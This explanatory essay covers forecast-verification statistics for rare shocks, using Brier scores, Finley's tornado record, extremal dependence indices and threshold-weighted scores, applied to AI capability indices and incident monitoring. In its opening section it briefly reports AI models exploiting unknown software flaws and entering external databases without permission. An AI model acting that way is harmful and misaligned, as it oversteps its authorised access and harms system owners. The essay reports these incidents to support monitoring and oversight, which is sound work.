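# How to judge early-warning indicators for rare, sudden AI events

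## Why a useful warning can look useless on average

An early-warning indicator is a quantity that people measure regularly to learn whether a shock (a rare, sudden event) is coming or has begun. Weather services use such indicators to watch for tornadoes, central banks for banking crises, and ecologists for the collapse of a lake or a fishery. In AI, the shocks of interest are a jump in AI capabilities and a serious incident, such as a system breaking into a database without authorisation. Most readings of an indicator come from calm periods, when no shock occurs. Those readings are little guide to how the indicator would behave before a shock, which is when people need it. Averaging its performance over all months can therefore make a useful indicator look worthless.

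### What people watch in AI

A capability index combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single score for each model. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with data from December 2021 onwards, though it advises caution about estimates from before 2023. Epoch AI found one change of pace in the ECI, where the leading models gained about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up in four measures of progress. Three showed one at about the time when developers introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. For the fourth, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results, which left little statistical power to detect a speed-up. As of April 2026, then, there was only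 one clear acceleration against which to test a capability index.

A company threshold is a line that an AI developer sets in its safety policy before its models reach it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one for AI speeding up AI research. It has two conditions, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and the automation of research by AI, rather than extra computing power or other inputs, must be a plausible cause. In November 2026 the company stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thought it had already met it. Outsiders can see little of the evidence. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic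 gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal data, then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

An incident monitor gathers reports of harm or misbehaviour by AI systems. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which passed in 2025, set up a channel for such reports. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out that models have exploited unknown software flaws and entered external databases without permission, risks that were hypothetical a year earlier. They expect such incidents to become more frequent, so the past rate may not predict the future rate well. Official reports can also miss incidents. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53 did not cover the hack involving OpenAI, so a month can look calm in the reports when it was not.

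All of these records are short and contain few serious shocks. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) looked at forecasts of AI that could do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They wrote that the relevant events in that field are "too rare to provide regular calibration feedback". Forecasters therefore cannot check whether the things they call 20% likely happen 20% of the time. The review also asks for monitoring that can not only extend trends but also detect discontinuities, which the record lacks.

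### A shock in one month out of fifty

As a made-up example, suppose a shock occurs in 2% of months. An analyst reads an indicator at the start of every month, and an alarm sounds if the reading crosses a threshold fixed beforehand. (Sarma and colleagues give an example of such a threshold for AI, the point at which AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.) The alarm sounds in 5% of months, and 20% of alarms are followed by a shock within the same month. In 100 typical months, there are five alarms, one of them followed by a shock, and 95 months without an alarm, one of which also has a shock.

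The base rate, the share of all periods in which a shock occurs, is 2%. The hit rate, the share of shocks that an alarm preceded, is 50%. Precision, the share of alarms that a shock followed, is 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of periods without a shock in which the alarm sounded. Here that is four months out of ninety-eight, or about 4.1%. *Forecast verification*, a reference site by meteorologists, distinguishes this from the false alarm *ratio*, the share of alarms that prove false, which here is 80%. A critic can correctly quote the 80% and a defender the 4.1%, because both figures count the same four false alarms. Someone deciding whether to prepare will care more about how the risk of a shock changes with an alarm. The risk is 20% after an alarm and about 1.05% (one in ninety-five) without one, a nineteenfold difference.

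Lead time, the time between the alarm and the shock, is under a month in this example. A longer lead time would be more useful but is harder to get. *Extreme Events* (Farazmand and Sapsis, 2018) describes an indicator for sudden bursts in a simulated turbulent flow. The indicator worked well one time unit ahead and had no predictive power beyond four time units.

None of these measures can settle on its own whether an indicator is good. An alarm that sounds constantly catches every event, as Farazmand and Sapsis note, and one that never sounds produces no false alarms, but neither is useful. Counting correct calls doesn't settle it either, because an analyst who never expects a shock is right in 98 months out of 100, while the indicator is right in only 95. Nikolopoulos (2025) explains in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* that as events become rarer, the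 periods without an event dominate the total in such measures, so the threshold with the best score moves towards never sounding the alarm.

### Scoring the probabilities

Probabilities allow a fairer test. The analyst forecasts a 20% chance of an event after an alarm and 1.05% otherwise, then compares the results with those of a baseline forecast, the simple forecast that an indicator must beat. Here the baseline is a constant 2%.

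The usual yardstick is the Brier score: the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it because weather forecasters were "playing the system", that is, forecasting something other than what they expected because it would earn a better mark. (The original version adds up the errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its values are double the modern ones.)

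The Brier score removes that temptation because it is a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define it in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes that the probability is p and states q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

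and the last term disappears only when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 20% and states 20% can expect a score of 0.16. Stating zero instead, so as not to cause alarm, raises the expected score to 0.20.

Applied to a hundred typical months, the score gives these results:

| Kind of month | Months in 100 | Squared error, indicator | Squared error, constant 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, then a shock | 1 | 0.6400 | 0.9604 |
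| Alarm, no shock | 4 | 0.0400 | 0.0004 |
| No alarm, but a shock | 1 | 0.9791 | 0.9604 |
| No alarm, no shock | 94 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| Average over all months | 100 | 0.0179 | 0.0196 |

Over a long record, the indicator has a better Brier score than the baseline, 0.0179 against 0.0196. Mason (2008) observed that when events are very infrequent, forecasters soon learn to state probabilities near zero and easily get low Brier scores. Only the comparison with the baseline is therefore informative. The indicator removes about 9% of the baseline's error, a modest gain for an alarm that signals a nineteenfold increase in risk.

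The gain is also very uneven. In months without a shock, the indicator scores worse than the constant forecast, 0.0017 against 0.0004, because of its false alarms. In shock months it scores better, 0.81 against 0.96. Each shock the alarm catches improves the running total by 0.32, and each false alarm worsens it by 0.04, so one catch offsets eight false alarms. The indicator raises only four false alarms per catch, so it scores better overall. But a false alarm comes every 25 months on average, and a catch only every 100.

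### What two years of data can show

Suppose the analyst has two years of data. If the months are independent of one another, the chance that all 24 pass without a shock is 0.98 to the power of 24, or about 62%. About 63% of these shock-free records contain at least one alarm, and in every one that does, the good indicator scores worse than the constant forecast. With one alarm, the indicator scores 0.0018 and the constant forecast 0.0004. To make up the loss, the indicator would need a record of more than eleven years with no shock and no further alarm.

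If a record contains neither a shock nor an alarm, the indicator scores slightly better, but only because its forecast of 1.05% is closer to zero than 2%. An analyst who forecast no risk at all would beat both with a perfect score of zero.

The Brier score ranks the two forecasts correctly once the record is long enough, so the problem is the lack of shocks in the record rather than the score. *Forecast verification* points out that rarer events require larger samples, and that pooled results lean towards the most common conditions, such as days with no severe weather. In a two-year record, those conditions may be the only ones present. Nikolopoulos notes a recurring concern that proper scoring rules may give too little weight to extreme outcomes because they average over everything, and proposes measures in which the trade-off between hits and false alarms stays the same however rare the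 event. Such measures may well help an institution choose a threshold when its data contain some events, but they do not help here because they require a hit rate, which cannot be calculated from a record without shocks.

### Two opposite errors

If the record contains no sudden events, an evaluator can go wrong in two ways. They might discard an indicator that works because it has so far raised only false alarms. They might also keep a worthless indicator because the event it is meant to predict hasn't happened yet, an excuse they can use no matter how many years pass without one.

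The second error is as easy to make as the first. Suppose an alarm sounds at random in 5% of months, and its owners use the same probabilities as before, 20% when it sounds and 1.05% when it doesn't. In the long run it scores 0.0213, worse than the constant forecast. But in two years without a shock, the random alarm sounds 1.2 times on average and the good indicator about once, so nobody could tell them apart on that evidence. A single shock would be far more informative, because the good indicator has a 50% chance of having sounded beforehand and the random alarm only 5%. Even then, an evaluator who scored only the months with shocks would give the best score to a forecaster who always predicted one.

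Lawmakers face a similar choice, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". A government that responds too early may entrench policies that do not work, while one that waits may leave society open to serious harm. SB 53 attempts to remedy this with more reporting, which will lengthen the record. But reporting cannot supply shocks that have not happened, and a new indicator may have to be evaluated before many of them occur.

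Sarma and colleagues note that weather and economic forecasters, unlike forecasters of advanced AI, can check their methods against decades of outcomes. These older fields are worth examining first because their longer records contain enough shocks to show which ways of testing an indicator work and which mislead.

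## Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 and the measures they led to

In the spring of 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, ran an experimental programme of tornado forecasts. Twice a day from March to May, he stated for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States whether conditions over the next eight hours (sixteen for some forecasts in May) were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. In July he published the results, and more than 95% of his forecasts had been correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, counts "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado, as Finley himself did, and pools the results:

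| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's forecasts were correct on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, an accuracy of 96.6%. Tornadoes occurred on only 51 of those occasions (1.8%), and he predicted 28 of them, a hit rate of 54.9%. He also predicted tornadoes on 72 of the 2,752 occasions without one, a false-alarm rate of 2.6%. Of his 100 tornado forecasts, 28 were correct, a precision of 28%.

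Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecast of "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time and would have required no study of the weather. A forecaster who did this would have missed Finley's 28 hits but avoided his 72 false alarms, a net gain of 44 correct forecasts.

Finley's forecasts were nevertheless informative. Ebert and Milne (2022) calculate in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* that 100 random warnings could be expected to produce fewer than two hits. Finley had about fifteen times as many. In 1893, Wladimir Köppen used the same data to compare what followed each kind of forecast. A tornado occurred after 28% of Finley's warnings and 0.9% of his all-clears. The accuracy score obscured this difference because it also counted 2,680 correct negatives, most of them easy.

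### The measures proposed in reply

Gilbert's first proposal was to leave the correct negatives out. His "ratio of verification" divides the hits by all occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed:

hits / (hits + false alarms + misses) = 28 / 123 = 0.228

Meteorologists now call this the critical success index, a name given to it in the 1970s by researchers who had reinvented it. Gilbert saw that hits due to chance raise the score, so he also proposed a version that subtracts the number of hits expected by chance from both the numerator and denominator. For Finley's table, that number is 1.8 and the resulting score is 0.216.

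The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce took a different route in November 1884. He imagined a forecaster who consults an infallible source on some occasions and guesses at random on the rest, and asked how often the source would be needed to produce the observed table. The answer is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate:

28 / 51 − 72 / 2,752 = 0.523

Finley's record is therefore what one would expect from someone who had perfect knowledge 52% of the time and otherwise issued warnings at random.

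The third measure bears the name of Heidke, who published it in 1926, although Murphy found that the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had derived it in 1888. It corrects accuracy for chance. With the same number of warnings issued at random, a forecaster would expect to be right 2,655.6 times, and the Heidke score is the share of the remaining distance to perfection that the real forecaster covers:

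(2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6) = 0.355

Doolittle had a low opinion of his own formula. He objected to averaging over two such different kinds of forecast at all, and argued that correcting the average for chance only made its worthlessness "less apparent".

A forecaster who never warns scores zero on all three measures. The measures are also hard to inflate by adding easy forecasts. Adding winter days on which nobody expects a tornado would push Finley's accuracy towards 100%, but it would leave the critical success index unchanged. However many such days were added, the Peirce score could not rise above 0.549, or the Heidke score above 0.371.

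### What each measure rewards

The measures differ in how many extra false alarms they allow for one more hit. One can find this number for each measure by changing a miss in Finley's table to a hit and counting how many extra false alarms would cancel the rise in score. The same calculation gives the probability of a tornado above which a forecaster who cares only about the score should issue a warning.

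| Measure | Finley's score | False alarms that one extra hit offsets | Warn if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.966 | 1 | 50% |
| Critical success index | 0.228 | 4.4 | 18.5% |
| Heidke score | 0.355 | 4.3 | 19% |
| Peirce score | 0.523 | 54 | 1.8% |

The Peirce score is the easiest of these to raise by warning more often. Each hit adds 1/51 to the score and each false alarm subtracts only 1/2,752, so an extra warning raises the expected score whenever the chance of a tornado is above the base rate. If Finley had issued 500 more warnings and caught 12 more tornadoes, his Peirce score would have risen from 0.523 to 0.581. His precision would have fallen from 28% to under 7%, his critical success index to 0.065 and his Heidke score to 0.092.

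Ebert and Milne nonetheless argue that the Peirce score is the only skill score in the literature that suits rare and severe events. They point out that a missed avalanche or tornado is usually far more serious than a false alarm, and that a measure that encourages forecasters not to issue warnings is dangerous. This is a good reason to reject accuracy, but a weaker reason to accept counting one missed tornado as heavily as 54 false alarms. That ratio comes from how rare tornadoes were in Finley's districts, not from anyone's estimate of the harm done by a missed tornado or a false alarm.

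The critical success index has a different weakness, which Gilbert himself noticed. It gives higher scores to forecasts of common events than to forecasts of rare ones, so a forecaster can improve the score by defining the event more broadly. When G. E. Curtis applied the index to Finley's forecasts for June 1885, he got 0.21. He then counted neighbouring districts together, because the original districts might be too small, and the index rose to 0.40 with no change in the forecasts. The broader definition may be justified, but whoever evaluates an indicator should choose the definition before looking at the results.

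### Why scores shrink as events become rarer

Two separate mechanisms push these scores down, and they call for different remedies.

The critical success index and the Heidke score fall when events become rarer, even if the forecaster is equally good at telling dangerous conditions from safe ones. Suppose Finley had kept the same hit rate and false-alarm rate but tornadoes had been ten times rarer. For every 28 hits, he would have had about 732 false alarms instead of 72. His critical success index would have dropped from 0.228 to 0.036 and his Heidke score from 0.355 to 0.066. His Peirce score would have stayed at 0.523 because it depends only on the two rates. Statisticians call such a measure base-rate independent. It allows a fair comparison between a decade with many events and one with few.

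The second mechanism, which also affects the Peirce score, appears when an evaluator makes the event more extreme, for instance by moving from heavy rain to very heavy rain. Forecasters usually catch a smaller share of the more extreme events. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, knew of no weather forecasting system whose hit rate had levelled off above zero as events became ever rarer. If the number of warnings equals the number of events, the critical success index is H / (2 − H), where H is the hit rate, so it falls to zero as H does. The Peirce and Heidke scores also fall to zero, so all three make extreme events look impossible to forecast. Accuracy rises towards 100% even for random forecasts, which makes the same events look easy to forecast.

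### Extremal dependence measures

Stephenson and colleagues proposed the extreme dependency score, which measures how fast the hit rate falls as events become rarer, instead of how low it is. The score is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for random ones. They tested it on 6,266 forecasts of six-hourly rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, made by the Met Office, Britain's weather service, between 1998 and 2003. They compared these with "persistence" forecasts, which assume that the next six hours will be like the last six. As the rainfall threshold rose, the score settled at about 0.65 for the Met Office and 0.35 for persistence, while the older scores for both fell towards zero.

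When the event becomes ten times rarer, a score of 0.65 implies that the hit rate falls by a little under 40%, and a score of 0.35 implies that it falls by about two thirds. The hit rate of random forecasts falls by 90%.

The score has a serious flaw, however, because its formula contains only the hit rate and the base rate. It ignores false alarms, so a forecaster who always warns gets a perfect 1. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, repaired this by putting the false-alarm rate, F, in place of the base rate. The result is the extremal dependence index (EDI):

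EDI = (log F − log H) / (log F + log H)

A second version, the symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI), adds terms in 1 − F and 1 − H, so that the score stays the same if one swaps the labels "event" and "non-event":

SEDI = [log F − log H − log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)] / [log F + log H + log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)]

The extremal dependence index (EDI) and its symmetric version (SEDI) range from −1 to 1, with 0 for random forecasts, and neither depends on the base rate. In a worked example, Ferro and Stephenson hold the hit rate at 55% and the false-alarm rate at 5% while raising the base rate from 10% to 30%. The older extreme dependency score drops from 0.59 to 0.34, while the EDI stays at 0.67.

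Finley's counts give an EDI of 0.72 and a SEDI of 0.75, but Ferro and Stephenson insist that an evaluator should first recalibrate the forecasts by moving the alarm threshold until there are as many alarms as events. Otherwise the score reflects both the quality of the forecasts and the forecaster's readiness to warn. Finley issued 100 warnings for 51 tornado occasions, but his published results contain only yes or no, so nobody can now raise his threshold to see which warnings he would still have issued. Recalibration may also be the wrong approach, because tornado services deliberately issue more warnings than there are tornadoes, and the public is affected by the warnings they actually issue.

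Forecasters can still game the new indices, though less easily than their predecessor. With Finley's counts, one extra hit raises the EDI about as much as 16 extra false alarms lower it, a ratio between those for the critical success index and the Peirce score. A forecaster who misses no events also gets an EDI of exactly 1, regardless of the number of false alarms, as long as at least one occasion passed without a warning.

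### Thresholds that drift to the extreme

Institutions also use these measures to choose the threshold for an alarm. They try every threshold on past data and keep the one with the best score. A measure can fail at this even if its value never reaches zero.

Nikolopoulos, whose 2025 framework the previous section mentioned, calls a metric rare-event-stable if its best threshold stays away from both extremes as the probability of the event approaches zero. Many metrics can be written, at least approximately, as

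A × hit rate − B × false-alarm rate + a constant

The ratio B / A is then the weight of false alarms relative to hits. The best threshold is the reading that is B / A times as common before an event as before a non-event. A metric is stable if this ratio approaches a finite number above zero as events become rarer. For accuracy, the ratio is the number of non-events per event, which is 54 in Finley's data and 999 at a base rate of one in a thousand. It grows without limit as events become rarer, so the best threshold for accuracy drifts towards never sounding the alarm. The Peirce score, which dates from 1884, is stable by this definition because its ratio is always 1.

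Nikolopoulos tested the idea on simulated indicator readings, with events ranging from one in a hundred to one in a million. Under the F1 score, a standard measure in machine learning that combines precision and hit rate, the best threshold rose from about 0.55 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same drift must affect the critical success index, because F1 is a rescaling of it and both always pick the same threshold. The framework's own metric is

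hit rate / (α × false-alarm rate + 1 − α)

where α, between 0 and 1, expresses how much an institution minds false alarms compared with misses. With α at 0.5, the best threshold averaged 0.39 and moved little.

Whether a stable threshold is desirable depends on how much harm a miss does. If the harms from a miss and from a false alarm are fixed, the threshold *should* rise as events become rarer, because the same reading then indicates a smaller risk. Nikolopoulos acknowledges this but assumes that the harm from a miss grows in proportion to the rarity of the event. That may be plausible for the failure of a large bank, but good measurement does not require it.

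Whether Finley outscores a forecaster who always warns also depends on α. On the new metric, constant warning scores exactly 1 for every α. Finley scores 1.07 with α at 0.5, but only 0.61 with α at 0.1, which gives a miss nine times as much weight as a false alarm. Constant warning scores higher than Finley for any α below about 0.46. A metric whose best threshold is away from the extremes can therefore still rank constant warning above a skilled forecaster.

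### Small numbers of events

Finley's record included 51 tornado occasions, more events than most fields discussed here are likely to have, but barely enough to judge his forecasts. In March, 6 of his 43 tornado warnings were correct and there were 13 tornado occasions, which gives a critical success index of 0.12. In the eight-hour forecasts for May, 8 of 10 warnings were correct and there were 14 tornado occasions, which gives an index of 0.50. The season, Finley's growing experience and luck could each explain the difference, and no formula applied to these counts can determine which did. The counts were also uncertain. Finley warned that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the districts, so some of his apparent false alarms may have been correct warnings of tornadoes that nobody reported.

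The extremal dependence measures also have this problem. For a recalibrated indicator with a hit rate of 50% and a base rate of 2%, the EDI is 0.74. With 50 events on record, Ferro and Stephenson's formula for the margin of error gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.84. With four events, the interval runs from 0.36 to beyond 1, the highest value the index can take, so the approximation no longer holds.

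The EDI is useless when there has been only one event. If there was also at least one false alarm, it is 1 when the indicator caught the event and −1, its minimum, when it did not. The SEDI is undefined, because it requires at least one hit, one miss, one false alarm and one correct negative. Both problems apply to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had shown only one clear acceleration by April 2026.

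Choosing a threshold also requires events. Every simulated sample in the rare-event-stable framework contained at least 20, even at a base rate of one in a million, because Nikolopoulos added up to 20 million non-events. In one set of simulations, the best threshold under balanced accuracy ranged from 0.24 to 0.60. Balanced accuracy is a rescaled Peirce score whose formula does not involve the base rate, so rarity itself cannot have caused this variation. The most likely cause is sampling noise, since the rarest settings had 20 events and the others had 100.

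## Growth and inflation forecasts judged only on extreme outcomes

Scoring forecasts only when a shock occurred, a practice called event-conditional evaluation, removes the easy correct negatives that inflated Finley's accuracy, but it also ignores false alarms. In the earlier example of a shock in 2% of months, suppose a forecaster announces a 100% chance of a shock every month. In the shock months, this forecaster gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while the honest indicator scores 0.81 and the constant forecast of 2% scores 0.96. Over all months, the same forecaster scores 0.98, about 55 times as bad as the indicator's 0.0179, because 98 of every 100 alarms are false.

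In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) named the problem facing forecasters who expect to be judged only after a disaster. They must choose between giving honest probabilities and being rated well. The public often does judge forecasters this way. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for not warning the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, economists who had predicted it gained a reputation for skill. Such reputations may be undeserved. Lerch and colleagues cite a study by Denrell and Fang (2010), which found that economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey who did better on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

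### Why weighting by outcome rewards exaggeration

Leaving out the calm periods is the same as multiplying each score by a weight of 1 for a shock and 0 otherwise. Any weight that varies with the outcome makes a proper score improper. Lerch and colleagues take this result from Gneiting and Ranjan, and it follows in four steps. Let g be the probability density that the forecaster believes in, S(F, y) a proper score for forecast F and outcome y (lower is better), and w(y) the weight.

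1. The forecaster's expected weighted score is the integral of w(y) S(F, y) g(y) over all outcomes.
2. Let c be the average weight, that is, the integral of w(y) g(y). Then h(y) = w(y) g(y) / c is never negative and integrates to 1, so it is itself a probability density.
3. The expected weighted score therefore equals c times the ordinary expected score of F in a world where outcomes follow h instead of g.
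4. Because S is proper, the best forecast in that world is h.

The best report is thus the forecaster's true belief reweighted by w. If calm months get zero weight, the best report is a 100% probability of a shock, however small the true probability. Keeping every month but giving shock months extra weight does not avoid the dilemma, because milder weights also distort the forecast. If shock months count ten times as much as other months, the best report is 17% when the true probability is 2%, and 71% when it is 20%.

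### A simulated extremist

Lerch and colleagues tested three forecasters on 10,000 simulated outcomes with mean 0 and variance 1. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, μ, and noise, which accounts for two thirds of the variance. The "perfect" forecaster knows μ, the "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution, and the "extremist" knows μ but always adds 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
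|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | μ | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | μ + 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error is ten times the perfect forecaster's over all cases, but it is the lowest of the three on the highest outcomes. High outcomes usually combine a high μ with positive noise that nobody could have predicted. When the outcome is 2, μ averages 0.67, so the perfect forecast is too low by 1.33 on average. The extremist's average forecast is 3.17, which is too high by 1.17.

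The reversal depends on how much of the outcome is noise. Under squared error, the extremist scores better on the highest 5% of outcomes only if noise makes up more than about 61% of the variance. Below that share, the restricted score ranks the forecasters correctly. The dilemma is therefore worst for events that are hard to predict, which probably include most of the shocks people want early warnings of.

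### Four models of US growth and inflation

The same paper compares four statistical models that forecast quarterly US economic growth and inflation between early 1985 and mid-2011 (106 quarters). Two "simple" models predict each variable from its own recent values, and two "joint" models predict growth, inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate together. Each pair has one model with constant coefficients and volatility (the typical size of its errors) and one in which both can drift over time.

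Each model states a whole probability distribution. The usual score for such a forecast is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome y will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if it was and 0 otherwise. For any single z, the squared difference between the two is a Brier score for a yes-or-no question. The CRPS adds up these scores over every possible threshold z, and a lower total is better.

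The researchers then kept only the extremes, about 10% of the quarters for each variable. For growth, these were quarters below 0.1%, and for inflation, quarters above 0.98%. The table gives the average CRPS for forecasts of the current quarter.

| Model | Growth, all quarters | Growth, lowest only | Inflation, all quarters | Inflation, highest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, constant | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.167 | 0.214 |
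| Simple, drifting | 0.292 | 0.659 | 0.143 | 0.236 |
| Joint, constant | 0.385 | 0.827 | 0.170 | 0.203 |
| Joint, drifting | 0.359 | 0.798 | 0.162 | 0.302 |

Over all quarters, the simple drifting model is best for both variables, both in the current quarter and four quarters ahead. On the extremes alone, it is never best. For growth in the current quarter it trails the simple constant model by only 0.005, which means little in a sample of about eleven quarters, but four quarters ahead it drops to third (0.970 against 0.870 for the simple constant model). For inflation it is third at both ranges. Lerch and colleagues write that the simple constant model is best on the extremes for both variables, but the joint constant model does better in most of their inflation figures.

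This is probably because the constant models generally had wider prediction intervals. A wider interval makes a forecast's score slightly worse in most quarters but better when the outcome is extreme, and the restricted score includes only the extreme outcomes. The restricted score also makes all four models seem to predict high inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which is absurd. The simple constant model scores 0.157 four quarters ahead and 0.214 for the current quarter, where lower is better.

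### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

Gneiting and Ranjan's remedy was to attach the weight to the thresholds. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

To concentrate on high outcomes, an evaluator sets w(z) to 1 for every z at or above some level r and to 0 below it. The score then adds up the Brier scores for the questions "will the outcome exceed z?" over those values of z. The evaluator asks these questions in every period, so a forecaster who exaggerates the risk scores worse in the calm periods. The score is proper because each Brier score is proper and the weights do not depend on the outcome. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, describe this score as the most extensively used threshold-weighted score.

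Suppose annual inflation is 2% in 18 years out of 20, 4% in one year and 6% in one year. Every year, an honest forecaster gives these outcomes probabilities equal to their frequencies, 90%, 5% and 5%, while an alarmist gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. The evaluator cares about inflation above 3%.

The honest forecaster gives a 10% chance that inflation will exceed each threshold between 3% and 4%, and a 5% chance for each threshold between 4% and 6%. In a year with 2% inflation, the honest forecaster scores 0.10² × 1 + 0.05² × 2 = 0.015, where 1 and 2 are the widths of the two ranges. The alarmist gives chances of 60% and 30%, and scores 0.60² × 1 + 0.30² × 2 = 0.54. In a year with 6% inflation, the correct answer is yes in both ranges, so the honest forecaster scores 0.90² × 1 + 0.95² × 2 = 2.615.

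| Inflation | Years in 20 | Honest forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 0.015 | 0.540 |
| 4% | 1 | 0.815 | 0.340 |
| 6% | 1 | 2.615 | 1.140 |
| Average, high years only | 2 | 1.715 | 0.740 |
| Average, all years | 20 | 0.185 | 0.560 |

The alarmist scores better in both high years and would win if the evaluator looked only at those. Over all 20 years, the honest forecaster wins easily. An evaluator can get the same scores by replacing every value below the threshold with the threshold, in both forecast and outcome, and then calculating the ordinary CRPS. This shortcut appears in *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025).

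In the simulation, the threshold-weighted score again ranks the extremist last, at 0.575 against 0.018 for the perfect forecaster. For current-quarter US growth and inflation, the simple drifting model ranks first again under this score, with 0.052 for growth and 0.018 for inflation, against 0.062 and 0.026 for the simple constant model.

The method requires outcomes that vary in size. If the outcome is only "shock" or "no shock", there is only one probability to score, and the threshold-weighted score is the Brier score times a constant. The method could help evaluate forecasts of how far a capability index will rise, but it adds nothing to the Brier score for forecasts of whether a serious incident will occur.

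### Likelihood scores for the tail

The logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is another proper score. Economists who wanted to stress one region of outcomes used to multiply it by a weight. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, pointed out that this favours forecasts with more probability in that region, as the general result above implies. They proposed two replacements. For outcomes above a threshold r, these take a simple form:

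- The **conditional likelihood score** is zero if the outcome is below r. Otherwise it is −log(f(y) / P), where f is the forecast density and P is the forecast probability of exceeding r.
- The **censored likelihood score** is −log(1 − P) if the outcome is below r, and −log f(y) otherwise.

The conditional score tests only how the forecaster distributes probability within the tail. In the inflation example, both forecasters think 4% and 6% equally likely if inflation exceeds 3%, so they get identical conditional scores every year, even though the alarmist thinks high inflation six times as likely as the honest forecaster does. The censored score also tests whether the forecaster gave the right probability of entering the tail. In a year with 2% inflation, it is 0.11 for the honest forecaster and 0.92 for the alarmist, and over the 20 years it averages 0.39 and 0.95. The censored score is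 clearly better for early warnings, because an alarm is about the probability of entering the tail. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) applies the censored score to each tail separately, which shows whether an adjustment improves both or merely moves probability from one to the other.

### Forecasts that consist of one number

Many forecasts are a single number, such as "25 mm of rain", and in 2017 Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to adapt the existing methods to them. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, found one. Taggart splits the squared error into two parts, one for values below a chosen level a and one for values above it. A forecaster who wants the best expected score on either part can do no better than to state the mean of what they believe. For forecast x and outcome y, the upper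 part is

(y − a)₊² − (x − a)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − a)₊

where (·)₊ means that negative values count as zero. The expression is zero if forecast and outcome are both below a, and it is the ordinary squared error if both are above.

In one of Taggart's tests, system A was accurate at low values and erratic at high ones, while system B was equally accurate throughout. Over 10,000 simulated cases, their mean squared errors were almost the same, at 4.14 for A and 4.02 for B. Values above 10 contributed 3.53 to A's error and 1.36 to B's, while values below 10 contributed 0.61 and 2.65. Splitting the error this way showed a large difference in the region of interest that the overall average had hidden, without discarding any cases.

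The method can penalize errors of the same size differently. With *a* set at 20 mm, a forecast of 15 mm followed by 25 mm of rain gets a penalty of 25, while a forecast of 25 mm followed by 15 mm gets 75. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters in practice by comparing a physics-based weather model with three AI models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora) on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. When scored only on the records that occurred, the physics-based model was generally best, but under Taggart's score it was considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times.

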